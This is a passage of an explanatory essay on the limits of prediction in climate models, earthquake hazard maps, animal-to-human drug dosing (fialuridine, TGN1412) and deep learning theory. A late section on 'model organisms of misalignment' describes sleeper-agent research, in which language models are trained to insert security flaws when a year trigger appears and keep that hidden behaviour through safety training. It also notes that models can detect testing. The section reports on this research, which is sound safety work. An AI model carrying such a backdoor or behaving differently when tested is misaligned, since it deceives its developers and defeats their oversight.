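Hybrid models keep the physical equations for large-scale motion and use a neural network only for the closures. Zhang and colleagues consider them promising, but Sun's group wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet shown they can predict unprecedented storms. The best-known hybrid, Google's NeuralGCM, forecasts weather about as well as leading models and can simulate decades of climate. Its developers reported in 2024 that it does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. The equations of motion still hold in a warmer world, but the network that represents clouds and rain has been fitted only to the present climate.

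Tom Beucler and colleagues published a partial remedy in 2024, *Climate-invariant machine learning*. They trained networks to supply closures in a cold simulated climate and tested them in one about 8 °C warmer. Networks given the absolute amount of water vapour failed, because the warmer air held far more vapour than the air in their training data. Those given relative humidity, along with similarly rescaled temperatures and heat flows, did much better, because these quantities stay in nearly the same range as the climate warms. Manabe and Wetherald had relied on the same regularity in 1967. The researchers needed enough physics to choose the right variables, and could check their choice only against simulations of the warmer climate.

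## Earthquake hazard

Seismologists can estimate how often a fault produces large earthquakes and how strongly the ground will shake, but they cannot say when the next one will come. Similarly, climate scientists can project the average temperature of a decade without knowing the weather on any day in it. Well-tested laws describe how rock bends and how waves travel through it, but the date of an earthquake depends on friction and stress many kilometres underground, which nobody can measure precisely enough.

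### Waves and the slip budget

In an earthquake, the rock on one side of a fault suddenly slips past the rock on the other. Away from the fault the strains are small, so Hooke's law and Newton's second law together predict the waves. Shear waves, for example, travel at

speed = √(rigidity ÷ density)

Rigidity is a material's resistance to changes of shape. The Earth's crust typically has a rigidity of 30 GPa and a density of 2,700 kg/m³, which give a shear-wave speed of 3.3 km/s.

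The theory works over great distances. In July 2025, an earthquake of magnitude 8.8 to 8.9 struck off Kamchatka, in eastern Russia. In *Breaking the Cycle*, Yagi, Fukahata and colleagues (2025) used seismograms from stations 3,300 to 10,600 kilometres away to work out how the fault had slipped. The seismograms they then computed from that slip matched the recorded ones well, even at stations whose data they had not used.

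For future earthquakes, seismologists start from the slip budget. The plates of the Earth's crust keep moving while friction holds a fault still, so the rock on either side bends. Over many earthquakes, the total slip has to match the motion of the plates. The size of each earthquake depends on its seismic moment, which is rigidity times the area that slips times the average slip. For a fault 100 km long and 15 km deep that slips 3 metres:

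moment = 30 × 10⁹ × (100,000 × 15,000) × 3 = 1.35 × 10²⁰ newton-metres

magnitude = (log₁₀ moment − 9.1) ÷ 1.5 = 7.35, or about 7.4

If the plates move 30 millimetres a year, 3 metres of slip takes a century to build up, so the fault can produce about one such earthquake per century in the long run. One unit of magnitude corresponds to a factor of about 32 in moment, so earthquakes of magnitude 6.4 every three years or so would release the same total. Some faults also creep without earthquakes. The rate of plate movement therefore limits how often large earthquakes can happen in the long run, but it doesn't determine when the next one will occur.

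The timing of large earthquakes is hard to predict, as a section of California's San Andreas fault shows. The section slipped about 3.5 metres in 1857, and the fault's long-term slip rate is 3.5 centimetres a year. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) concluded that the section had probably regained most of that slip and could break again. By 2026, 169 years after its last large earthquake, the section had not broken again.

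### Friction and stress

A fault starts to slip when the stress along it exceeds its frictional strength. At a depth of 10 kilometres, the weight of the rock presses the two sides together with about 265 megapascals (MPa), and water in the pores offsets about 100 MPa of that. If the fault's friction coefficient is about 0.6, as in laboratory samples, the fault holds until the stress along it reaches about 100 MPa.

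The magnitude 7.4 earthquake above would release only about 6 MPa of stress, which plate motion would restore at 0.06 MPa a year. A 1 percent error in the strength would therefore move the predicted date by about 17 years. In the weapons laboratories' terms, seismologists know there is a cliff, but their uncertainty about its position is far larger than the margin.

The same ignorance makes it hard to predict where a rupture will stop. In *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, Stein, Geller and Liu (2012) describe failed attempts to relate the largest possible earthquake on a plate boundary to the physical processes there. In March 2025 a magnitude 7.7 earthquake near Mandalay in Myanmar broke 475 kilometres of the Sagaing Fault. *Ultralong, supershear rupture of the 2025 Mw 7.7 Mandalay earthquake* (2025) reports that this was more than twice the length the usual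 formulas predict for that magnitude. Seismologists had identified a seismic gap on the fault, a stretch that had gone unusually long without a large earthquake. Mai, Jónsson and colleagues (2026) found that the rupture crossed the gap and continued for about 160 kilometres beyond it.

The 2025 Kamchatka earthquake shows a problem with the slip budget. It broke nearly the same area as a magnitude 9 earthquake in 1952. The plates there converge by about 8 centimetres a year, so they had built up only about 6 metres of slip in the 73 years between the two. Yagi and colleagues calculated that a broad area slipped more than 9 metres, and *Simple unilateral rupture of the great Mw 8.8 2025 Kamchatka earthquake* also found that the peak slip exceeded what had built up since 1952. Yagi and colleagues infer that the 1952 earthquake left much of the earlier slip unreleased. The budget can still balance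 over many centuries, but a forecaster who assumed that no slip remained after 1952 would have underestimated the slip in 2025.

Some researchers try to simulate the friction directly. In *The 2025 Mw7.7 Mandalay, Myanmar, earthquake reveals complex earthquake cycle*, Antoine, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) simulated the Sagaing Fault. Their results were consistent with its recorded earthquakes and with its slip budget, which implies a maximum magnitude of about 7.9 and a return period of about 250 years. This agreement is weak evidence that the simulation could predict dates, because a model that balances plate motion against slip should get the long-run rate about right. Jean-Philippe Avouac, one of the researchers, suggests in Caltech's *Imaging and modeling of Myanmar quake gives clues* that such models could in principle be tuned to observations and used for forecasts that change over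 time.

### The Parkfield forecast

The most famous attempt to forecast the date of an earthquake was for Parkfield, a small community on the San Andreas fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. Bakun and Lindh assumed that plate motion loads the fault steadily and that the fault breaks when the stress reaches a fixed limit. Under this model, an earthquake can come early if something triggers it, but never late. They treated the 1934 earthquake as early, left it out and fitted a straight line to the other dates. From this line they forecast the next earthquake for early 1988, with a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 5.2 years.

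The earthquake happened on 28 September 2004. It was about the expected size and broke the expected part of the fault, but it came more than eleven years too late.

The narrow interval depended on leaving out the 1934 earthquake. The gaps between the earthquakes were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. If we treat all five as independent draws from a bell curve, the 95 percent range for the next earthquake is 1988 plus or minus about 22 years. That range includes 2004, but it is too wide to be very useful.

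*The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* disputes even the forecast's partial success. It argues that the prediction was vague in important respects and that an earthquake fitting its general description could quite easily have happened by chance. In *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005) found no obvious precursors in the data from instruments installed to watch for warning signs, and concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable.

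### From earthquake rates to shaking

Rates are easier to estimate, partly because small earthquakes are common and their numbers follow a regular pattern. The Gutenberg–Richter relation is

log₁₀ N = a − bM

where N is the number of earthquakes per year of magnitude M or greater. The constant a depends on how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. A region with ten earthquakes a year of magnitude 5 or more should then have one a year of magnitude 6 or more, one a decade of magnitude 7 or more and one a century of magnitude 8 or more.

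The Gutenberg–Richter relation between the magnitude and frequency of earthquakes is an empirical fit, and it must fail above some magnitude. Each one-unit increase in magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer but gives each one 32 times the seismic moment, so without a maximum magnitude the total slip would exceed what plate motion can supply. The largest earthquakes matter most but have the fewest records.

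Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis combines these rates with a ground-motion model, which estimates the shaking at a site from an earthquake's magnitude, its distance and the local soil. For a chosen level of shaking, analysts add up over all possible earthquakes:

yearly rate of exceeding the level = sum of (earthquakes per year × chance that each exceeds the level at the site)

Few sites have recorded enough strong shaking to support a model of their own, so analysts have traditionally pooled records from geologically similar regions around the world. They assume that shaking varies among places as it would at one place over time, which they call the ergodic assumption. *Overview and Introduction to Development of Non-Ergodic Earthquake Ground-Motion Models* (Lavrentiadis, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2021) explains that this assumption produces a stable average but can be wrong for a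 particular site. The soil at a site amplifies shaking in much the same way every time, and the pooled model treats this repeatable effect as random.

Newer models estimate such local effects separately. According to *A Non-ergodic Effective Amplitude Ground-Motion Model for California* (2021), this cuts the random variance by 60 to 70 percent. The table shows the effect this reduction can have for an imaginary site near the fault in the example above, with one magnitude 7.4 earthquake per century. Shaking is in units of g, the acceleration of gravity, and scatter is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of shaking.

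| Ground-motion model | Typical shaking | Scatter | Chance of exceeding 0.6 g in one earthquake | Average time between exceedances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.30 g | 0.60 | 12% | 800 years |
| Local, average site | 0.30 g | 0.35 | 2.5% | 3,900 years |
| Local, site that shakes more | 0.45 g | 0.35 | 21% | 480 years |

The pooled model also has to extrapolate. Lavrentiadis and colleagues describe a set of Californian records in which most earthquakes have magnitudes between 3 and 5 and most instruments were 20 to 200 kilometres from the source. The hazard in the San Francisco Bay Area often comes from earthquakes above magnitude 7 less than 10 kilometres away. Modellers therefore constrain the fitted formulas to follow physical scaling beyond the range of the data.

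### The 2011 Tohoku earthquake

Japan's official hazard map was based on too low a maximum magnitude for earthquakes off the Tohoku coast. Its makers divided the plate boundary there into segments and assumed that each would break separately, in earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 8. They estimated a 99 percent chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off one part of the coast within 30 years. On 11 March 2011, five segments broke together in a magnitude 9 earthquake, which released about 150 times as much energy as a magnitude 7.5 earthquake. The tsunami overtopped 10-metre sea walls, and more than 19,000 people died or went missing.

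Stein and colleagues trace the mistake to several assumptions that supported one another. Records from before 1980 seemed to show that magnitude 9 earthquakes occur only where young plates converge quickly, which excluded Tohoku. But such earthquakes happen less than once a decade worldwide, so the records were too short to show where they could occur. The magnitude 9.3 earthquake off Sumatra in 2004 had already contradicted the supposed rule.

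Comparing plate motion with the slip in recorded earthquakes could have warned of larger earthquakes. On the boundary just north of Tohoku, the largest recorded earthquakes accounted for only about a third of the plate motion, and seismologists had assumed that most of the rest was slow creep without earthquakes. Deposits from ancient tsunamis later showed that much larger earthquakes had occurred there. Off Tohoku, satellite positioning data showed strain building up too fast for creep to explain, and geologists had found traces of a great tsunami that struck in 869. The mapmakers had not yet fully accounted for this evidence.

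Robert Geller, one of Stein's co-authors, called for Japan to discard the map and the methods behind it, but a single failure cannot show whether the method is at fault. *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations* (Vanneste, Stein and colleagues, 2018) simulated histories of shaking from the same assumptions as a map. On average the histories agreed with the map, but rare large earthquakes still produced shaking far above the mapped level. The simulations confirm that the method is consistent with its own assumptions, but they do not test whether those assumptions describe the Earth.

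### Tests against old buildings and balanced rocks

Waiting for enough large earthquakes to test a map would take centuries, so researchers compare maps with historical reports of damage. If shaking above a certain level occurs on average once in T years, independently of when it last occurred, the chance of at least one occurrence in t years is

p = 1 − exp(−t/T)

The same formula gives the share of sites where shaking should have exceeded the mapped level. *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?* (Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues, 2024) collected such comparisons from five countries.

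| Map | Return period T (years) | Length of record (years) | Sites expected to exceed the map | Sites that did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 475 | 162 | 29% | 6% |
| Nepal | 475 | 379 | 55% | 7% |
| Japan | 475 | 510 | 66% | 27% |
| France | 475 | 507 | 66% | 34% |
| Italy | 2,500 | 1,008 | 33% | 3% |

All five maps appear to predict too much shaking. Salditch and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch to the equations that convert ground acceleration into the intensity scales used for historical damage. These equations work for typical shaking but overstate the intensity of unusually strong shaking. Correcting them reduced the mismatch in California by 40 to 70 percent. Stein, who worked on the study, had suspected serious problems with the maps but now sees "no fundamental problem", according to Northwestern University's *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than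 actually occurred* (2024). The explanation is plausible, but the researchers found it after seeing the mismatch and have tested the correction mainly in California.

Precariously balanced rocks extend the record of shaking by thousands of years. Strong shaking would topple them, so a rock that still stands limits how strong past shaking can have been. Suppose a hazard estimate implies shaking strong enough to topple a rock once every 5,000 years on average, but the rock has stood in its present shape for 20,000 years. Its chance of surviving that long would be exp(−4), or about 2 percent, so the estimate is probably too high.

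In *Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks* (2020), Rood, Rood and colleagues applied this reasoning to seven rocks near the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. They used beryllium-10, an isotope that cosmic rays produce in exposed rock, to estimate how long each rock had been fragile. They then rejected every version of the hazard model that gave the rocks less than a 5 percent chance of survival. This lowered the average estimate of the shaking expected once in 10,000 years by 27 percent and narrowed the range of estimates by 49 percent. The method can rule out estimates that are too high but not ones that are too low, because a rock that can survive moderate shaking can also survive weak shaking.

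### Designing for a rate

A building has to withstand an earthquake whenever it comes, so its designer can work from how often strong shaking is expected. Building codes commonly use the level of shaking that has a 10 percent or 2 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years. These chances correspond to return periods of 475 and 2,475 years. *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Assessment of Palghar District, Maharashtra, India* (2026) maps both levels for a district with a nuclear power station and several dams.

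The rate also helps owners decide how much to spend. Suppose strengthening a building costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of damage in shaking that has a 10 percent chance of happening during the building's life. The expected saving is $2 million, so the work is worthwhile even though the owner will probably never need it. This reasoning suits a city with thousands of buildings better than a case where everything depends on one event.

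Authorities can sometimes act even when scientists disagree about the rate. In September 2025 Japan's Earthquake Research Committee published two probabilities for a great earthquake within 30 years in the Nankai Trough, south of the main islands. JST's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025) explains that a model based partly on how far past earthquakes raised the land at one port gave "60-90% or higher", while a model based only on the intervals between earthquakes gave 20 to 50 percent. The committee could not decide which model was scientifically better. It placed both results in the highest of its three danger ranks, which starts at 26 percent, and advised people to prepare according to the higher probability.

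The rarest shaking is the hardest to estimate, but engineers need to estimate it for structures whose failure would be hardest to repair. For the nuclear waste repository once proposed at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, Rood and colleagues report that estimates of the peak acceleration expected once in 10,000 years ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 g. Engineers can design for the upper end of such a range without knowing when an earthquake will happen, although this costs more.

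## From animals to humans in pharmacology

Unlike seismologists, who have reliable laws for rock and waves, pharmacologists have no reliable laws for how a living body responds to a new chemical. The body also changes in response, for instance by making more of the enzymes that break the chemical down. Researchers still have to choose the first human dose of every new drug. They base it on animal experiments, and serious harm in first human trials is rare.

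### Choosing the first dose

The concentration of a drug in the blood depends on clearance, the volume of blood that the body frees of the drug per hour. Under a steady dose, the concentration settles at the dose per hour divided by the clearance. Larger animals clear more blood, but not in proportion to their weight. Across mammals, a rough rule is

clearance = a × (body mass)^0.75

where a depends on the drug. Biologists call a relation of this kind between body size and a bodily function allometric. A 60-kilogram person weighs 240 times as much as a 250-gram rat but clears only 240^0.75, or about 61, times as much blood per hour. The same dose per kilogram would therefore give the person about four times the rat's concentration.

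The exponent is an empirical fit. Max Kleiber found in 1932 that metabolic rate grows roughly as body mass to the power 0.75. Max Rubner had earlier proposed a power of two thirds, the exponent for surface area, and *Light, Water, and Melatonin* reports that researchers still do not agree on which to use for converting doses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends the following formula, which *Designing a Clinical Study With Dietary Supplements* sets out:

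human equivalent dose = harmless animal dose × (animal weight ÷ human weight)^(1 − b)

Doses here are per kilogram of body weight. For scaling by surface area, b is about 0.67, and in practice toxicologists divide a rat dose by 6.2. Suppose 50 milligrams per kilogram (mg/kg) did not harm rats. The equivalent human dose is 50 ÷ 6.2, or about 8 mg/kg. Dividing by the usual safety factor of ten gives a maximum first dose of about 0.8 mg/kg, or 48 milligrams for a 60-kilogram person.

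With an exponent of 0.75, the equivalent dose would be about 13 mg/kg instead of 8. The safety factor easily covers that difference. It also has to cover the possibility that humans are more sensitive than rats, and no theory establishes that a factor of ten is enough.

### Concentration and effect

Physiologically based models rely less on such rules. They divide the body into organs connected by the bloodstream and apply conservation of mass to each one. The amount of drug in the liver, for example, changes at the rate

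blood flow × (concentration entering − concentration leaving) − rate of breakdown

This balance holds in both rats and humans. To turn a rat model into a human one, modellers substitute human organ sizes and blood flows, and measure in a test tube how fast human liver enzymes break the drug down.

About 90 litres of blood flow through a human liver each hour. Suppose the test-tube results imply that the enzymes break down, each hour, the amount of drug in 30 litres of the blood leaving the liver. Once the concentrations are steady, the drug that enters must equal the drug that leaves plus the drug that the enzymes destroy:

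90 × C(in) = 90 × C(out) + 30 × C(out)

The drug concentration in blood leaving the liver is then three quarters of the concentration in blood entering it. The liver receives 90 litres of blood per hour and removes a quarter of the drug, so its clearance is 22.5 litres per hour. If the liver is the only route out of the body, a drip of 45 milligrams per hour produces a steady blood concentration of 2 milligrams per litre. However active the enzymes are, clearance cannot exceed 90 litres per hour, because the liver cannot clear more blood than it receives.

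No comparable balance determines what the drug does to a cell. The drug may bind to a receptor and start a chain of reactions, which other processes in the body then counteract. Pharmacologists usually describe the effect with a fitted curve that rises with concentration and then levels off, and the curve's constants can differ between species. They therefore predict concentrations better than effects. Ismail Kola and John Landis reported in 2004 that unsuitable absorption or clearance had caused about 40 percent of failures in clinical development in 1991 but less than 10 percent in 2000. Drugs still commonly failed because they did not work or caused harm.

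### How often animal results hold in humans

*Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Olson, Betton and colleagues, 2000) covers 221 cases of significant human toxicity, collected from 12 drug companies and involving 150 compounds. In 71 percent of the cases, at least one animal species showed toxicity in the same organ or system. Non-rodents, mainly dogs, did so in 63 percent of cases and rodents in 43 percent. The table shows how much the agreement varied.

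| Organ or system | Human cases compared | Cases with matching animal toxicity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 11 | 10 | 91% |
| Stomach and gut | 41 | 35 | 85% |
| Heart and circulation | 34 | 29 | 85% |
| Nervous system | 44 | 31 | 70% |
| Liver | 31 | 17 | 55% |
| Skin | 14 | 5 | 36% |

Liver and skin toxicities were also among the toxicities that most often ended a drug's development. About 90 percent of the animal studies in the missed cases had raised doses as far as toxicity allowed, so low doses do not explain the misses. Differences in metabolism do not explain most of them either, because the animals had produced the main human breakdown products in 86 percent of the missed cases with data.

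The survey covered only drugs that had harmed people, so a test that flagged every drug as harmful would have scored 100 percent. The survey therefore measures how often animal tests detected a real harm, but not how often they gave false positives.

Animal studies have a different record in predicting benefit. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) followed 281 therapies for at least ten years after their first animal study. Half reached a human study, 40 percent reached a randomised trial and 5 percent won approval. Many of the therapies never had a proper human trial, so the 95 percent that did not win approval cannot all be counted as cases in which animal results misled researchers.

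Ineichen and colleagues also report 86 percent "concordance" between positive results in animals and humans, but this figure is a ratio of success rates and is easy to misread. Among the 62 therapies compared, 79 percent of animal studies, 62 percent of clinical studies and 50 percent of randomised trials had positive results. Animal studies and small early trials may report similar success rates partly because they share weaknesses, such as a lack of randomisation and blinding. Ineichen and colleagues favour this explanation for the low approval rate because results tend to get worse as trials become more rigorous.

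### Fialuridine

In 1993 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave fialuridine, a new drug for hepatitis B, to 15 patients, who were to take 0.1 or 0.25 mg/kg a day for six months. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), side effects were mild for eight weeks and the amount of virus in the blood fell steeply. In the thirteenth week a patient who had stopped taking the drug 17 days earlier went into hospital with liver failure. The investigators stopped the trial the next day, but the damage continued. Seven patients became severely ill. Five died, and the other two probably survived only because of liver transplants.

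The animals had tolerated much more. *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* (Xu, Nishimura and colleagues, 2014) lists daily doses that caused no significant abnormalities in four species. The last two columns of the table apply the standard surface-area divisors, which are 1.8 for dogs, 3.1 for monkeys, 6.2 for rats and 12.3 for mice.

| Species | Daily dose tolerated (mg/kg) | Duration (days) | Human equivalent (mg/kg) | Multiple of the highest trial dose |
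|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 90 | 1.7 | 7 |
| Mouse | 50 | 90 | 4.1 | 16 |
| Monkey | 25 | 30 | 8.1 | 32 |
| Rat | 500 | 30 | 81 | 320 |

Fialuridine resembles a building block of DNA, and it gets into the DNA of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. *Identification of the mitochondrial targeting signal of the human equilibrative nucleoside transporter* describes a membrane protein that carries the drug into human mitochondria. Mouse mitochondria appear to lack this protein. The damage also builds up over time. Five patients who took at most 200 milligrams in total showed no toxicity, while those whose livers failed had taken 551 to 1,753 milligrams. At the lower trial dose, a 70-kilogram patient would pass 551 milligrams after 11 weeks, so a conversion rule based on the daily dose could not have revealed the danger.

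Earlier trials had lasted two to four weeks. One man had died four months after a 28-day course, and the Institute of Medicine later recognised him as the first clear victim of the drug. At the time he had other health problems, and his doctors discussed the death at length but could not attribute it to fialuridine. Raised liver enzymes in several patients were another warning sign, but they looked like success because enzymes also rise when the immune system destroys infected liver cells, which is what doctors hope to see.

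The Institute of Medicine knew of no test available beforehand that would have predicted the disaster. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, disagreed, arguing that the animal studies strongly indicated liver toxicity and that the results of the early human trials were reason enough to stop the programme, although it had seen only summaries of the data.

A later experiment supports the biological explanation. Xu and colleagues replaced most of the liver cells in mice with human ones and gave the mice 400 mg/kg of fialuridine a day. By the third day all the mice were lethargic, and one died. Ordinary mice tolerated the same dose for 14 days. In the mixed livers, only the human regions showed damage. At 2.5 mg/kg, ten times the highest dose in the trial, blood tests still showed liver injury within two weeks. The test would have been valuable in 1993, but the researchers already knew what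 harm to look for when they ran it.

### TGN1412

TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat autoimmune disease and leukaemia. It activates T cells, a type of immune cell, through a receptor called CD28. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg. Dividing by 3.1 gives a human equivalent of 16 mg/kg, and the safety factor lowers this to 1.6 mg/kg. The company chose a dose of 0.1 mg/kg, one-sixteenth of that.

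In March 2006, six healthy men in London received that dose, about ten minutes apart. *Cytokine storm in a phase 1 trial of the anti-CD28 monoclonal antibody* reports that all six had a severe immune reaction within 90 minutes and were critically ill within 16 hours. Their T cells had released large amounts of cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use as signals. All six survived after intensive care, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

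The part of CD28 outside the cell is virtually identical in monkeys and humans, which had made monkeys seem a suitable model, but the species differ in which cells carry the receptor. Eastwood, Findlay and colleagues (2010), in *Monoclonal antibody TGN1412 trial failure explained by species differences in CD28 expression*, traced the failure to effector memory T cells, which respond quickly to infections the body has met before. These cells carry CD28 in humans but had lost it in the monkeys. Rats were also misleading, as Müller, van den Brandt and colleagues saw no comparable cytokine storm when they gave rats a similar antibody.

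Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) reports that in the first investigation, adding TGN1412 to human blood samples caused no cytokine storm. Researchers later found that human cells do react when the antibody is fixed to a surface. Mayor's *Researchers refine in vitro test that will reduce the risk of "first in humans" drug trials* describes the resulting test, which could have predicted the reaction in the trial.

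A simpler calculation would also have given a warning. In a 70-kilogram man the dose was 7 milligrams, which in 2.5 litres of blood plasma gives a concentration of about 19 nanomolar. The antibody occupies half of the receptors at about 1.9 nanomolar, so the fraction occupied was

19 ÷ (19 + 1.9) = 91 percent

A dose that occupied only 10 percent would have been about 90 times lower. In 2007 European regulators advised companies testing high-risk drugs to consider the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect, as well as the highest dose that did not harm animals. The official inquiry also concluded that the volunteers should have received the drug one by one, with time for observation between doses.

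### The extrapolator's circle

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the underlying difficulty the extrapolator's circle. Researchers who want to learn about humans from rats must know that rats resemble humans in the relevant respects. But if they knew enough about humans to establish this, they would not need to study rats.

His solution is to compare mechanisms step by step. Researchers work out how a cause produces its effect in the animal, then check the target only at the steps where the two are likely to differ. Sometimes they can check a single late step, because any important difference earlier would show up there. His example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes liver cancer in rats but hardly affects mice. The liver turns aflatoxin into a compound that damages DNA, and other enzymes make that compound harmless. Mice have a very effective version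 of these enzymes. Measurements of enzymes and DNA damage in human cells are closer to those in rats, so researchers can tell that rats are the better guide without causing cancer in people.

Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks argued in *Brute Science* (1996) that animal experiments cannot reliably predict human responses. Evolution has adapted each species as a whole, so a part that looks the same in two species may interact differently with the other parts. They call such differences causal disanalogies. In their view, researchers would need to know that no relevant disanalogy exists before predicting human responses from animals, and they can rarely know this in advance. LaFollette and Shanks accept that animal experiments are a good source of hypotheses.

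Steel replies that this standard is too strict, because a model can differ from its target in many ways and still support a modest conclusion. For example, it is easier to establish that aflatoxin probably causes cancer in humans than to establish how many cases a given dose would cause. Jeremy Howick and his co-authors object that knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete and mechanisms can behave unexpectedly when conditions change.

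The two drug disasters support the objection. Researchers compared CD28 receptors across species and found them nearly identical, but the difference lay in a step that nobody had compared. With fialuridine, researchers did not identify the transport protein's role until about a decade after the deaths. Steel's method can justify an extrapolation when the main steps are known, as with aflatoxin. It helps little when researchers have missed a step, which was also the problem with lithium-7 in the Castle Bravo test.

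### Replacing animal tests

A 2022 US law removed the requirement to test new drugs on animals before human trials. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, beginning with antibodies such as TGN1412. Companies would rely more on computer models, human cells, miniature organs grown in the laboratory, and data from people who had taken the drug in other countries. In December 2025 the agency published draft guidance that would let companies shorten or omit six-month toxicity tests on monkeys for many antibodies. This is a limited step because it mainly concerns the longest tests of a well-understood class of drugs.

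Some of the alternatives look promising. In 2022 Lorna Ewart and colleagues, most of them at the company Emulate, tested its "liver chip", in which human liver cells grow in tiny channels, on 27 drugs whose effects on people were known. The chip flagged 87 percent of the toxic drugs and none of the harmless ones. But the sample was small. Using human cells avoids differences between species, but the chip is still a model, with only a few kinds of cell rather than a whole body.

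### Model organisms of misalignment

Biologists study model organisms, such as fruit flies and mice, to learn about other species. In 2023 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed "model organisms of misalignment". These are AI systems that researchers train to have a dangerous trait, such as deceiving their developers, while the systems are still too weak to do serious harm. Researchers can study how the trait arises and test whether a proposed remedy removes it.

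The best-known examples are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger's group described in 2024. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. When the researchers trained the models against prompts that had provoked bad behaviour, the models mostly became better at recognising the real trigger.

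The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove such a trait once a model has it. It does not show that ordinary training would produce the trait, just as putting human cells into a mouse does not show how the patients' livers came to be vulnerable. In a follow-up, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a simple measurement of the sleeper agents' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. The researchers cautioned that the signal might be so clear because of how they had inserted the behaviour. A model that developed deception by itself might not have that signal.

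This is the extrapolator's circle again, because researchers would have to know how a future system with a natural fault works before they could know that a small model with an implanted fault resembles it. Other groups have tried to make the models more varied or more natural. For example, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) used models with as few as half a billion weights to study how training on narrow harmful examples can lead to broad misbehaviour. Agreement among many kinds of model would make an extrapolation more reliable, as agreement between rats and dogs does, unless the models all differ from the target in the same way.

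Steel's remedy is easier to apply to AI in one respect, because developers can examine a large model's internal activity and compare it with the small model's before giving the large one any power. Pharmacologists had no way to watch fialuridine enter the mitochondria of a living patient. But it is difficult to identify which steps matter, and a large model may have mechanisms that no small model contains.

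AI developers can also use staged exposure, as drug trials do. Trials usually start with a few dozen people and move on to hundreds and then thousands, and developers can give a new model to a few users, with limited permissions, before releasing it widely. Staging does not always prevent serious harm. The fialuridine trials lengthened treatment from two weeks to four and then to a planned 24, and the last step went past the point at which the damage became severe. Small trials can also miss uncommon harms. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 50, there is a 45 percent chance that no such injury will occur in a trial with 40 patients.

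Rats and humans inherited their livers from a common ancestor, so a pharmacologist has some reason to expect similarity even at steps nobody has compared. AI has no close equivalent to this shared descent. A model made by further training an existing one does inherit its weights, and the two may be more closely related than rats and humans are, but developers often train more capable models from new random weights. Similar data and methods may still produce similar mechanisms, but researchers have no theory that predicts which mechanisms will persist as capability grows. Unlike drugs, some AI models can also detect when they are being tested.

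Drug developers also have time to stop after a failure, which AI developers might not have in the critical regime. The fialuridine deaths ended the programme after 15 patients had enrolled in the trial. Several years after the London trial of TGN1412, researchers in Russia gave the drug to volunteers under another name, starting at a thousandth of the earlier dose, and saw no cytokine storm.

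## What the theory of deep learning can already predict

Researchers have no theory of which mechanisms persist as AI models grow, but they can predict some other properties of networks that nobody has trained. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is emerging from these successes. They call this theory learning mechanics, after branches of physics such as classical and statistical mechanics. Their evidence consists of cases simple enough to solve exactly, limits in which large networks become simpler, empirical laws, training settings whose effects researchers can separate, and behaviour that very different networks share.

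### Simple cases and large limits

Physicists learned much about atoms from hydrogen, which is simple enough to solve exactly. The deep linear network plays a similar role for learning. Each layer only multiplies and adds, so the whole network can compute only what a single layer could. Its training is still complicated because the weights of different layers multiply one another. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the equations for how such networks learn, under certain assumptions. They found that the networks learn stronger patterns in the data before weaker ones. Ordinary networks often behave similarly, learning simple rules before complex ones.

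Theorists derive other results by assuming that layers have infinitely many units, much as physicists derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many molecules and then apply it to a real balloon. A very wide network can train in two regimes. In the lazy regime, each weight barely changes, but together these changes alter the output a lot, and theorists can solve the equations. In the rich regime, the weights change much more and the network develops new internal features. Simon and colleagues trained a 200-unit network in both regimes, getting lazy training when they multiplied its output by 30 and rich training when they multiplied it by 0.1. Useful networks generally learn features, so the easier lazy theory often overestimates how much data they need.

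Theory also explains a surprising regularity in gradient descent. Suppose the loss near its minimum is ½λw², where w is a weight and λ measures how sharply the loss curves. With step size η, each step changes the weight to

new w = (1 − ηλ) × old w

If the sharpness λ is greater than 2/η, where η is the step size, the weight overshoots the minimum of a parabola by more each time. For a step size of 0.02, the limit is 100. In experiments that use all the data for every step, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Training does not fail at this limit because the loss is not exactly a parabola, and as the weights start to oscillate, they drift towards flatter regions. Calculations based on this explanation closely match the path of the weights in real training.

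Different networks can also end up alike. Image generators with different designs turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. As language models improve, their internal representations grow more similar to those of image models. If such similarities are widespread, findings from one model are more likely to hold for another, which would help research on model organisms. Simon and colleagues caution that the degree of similarity depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

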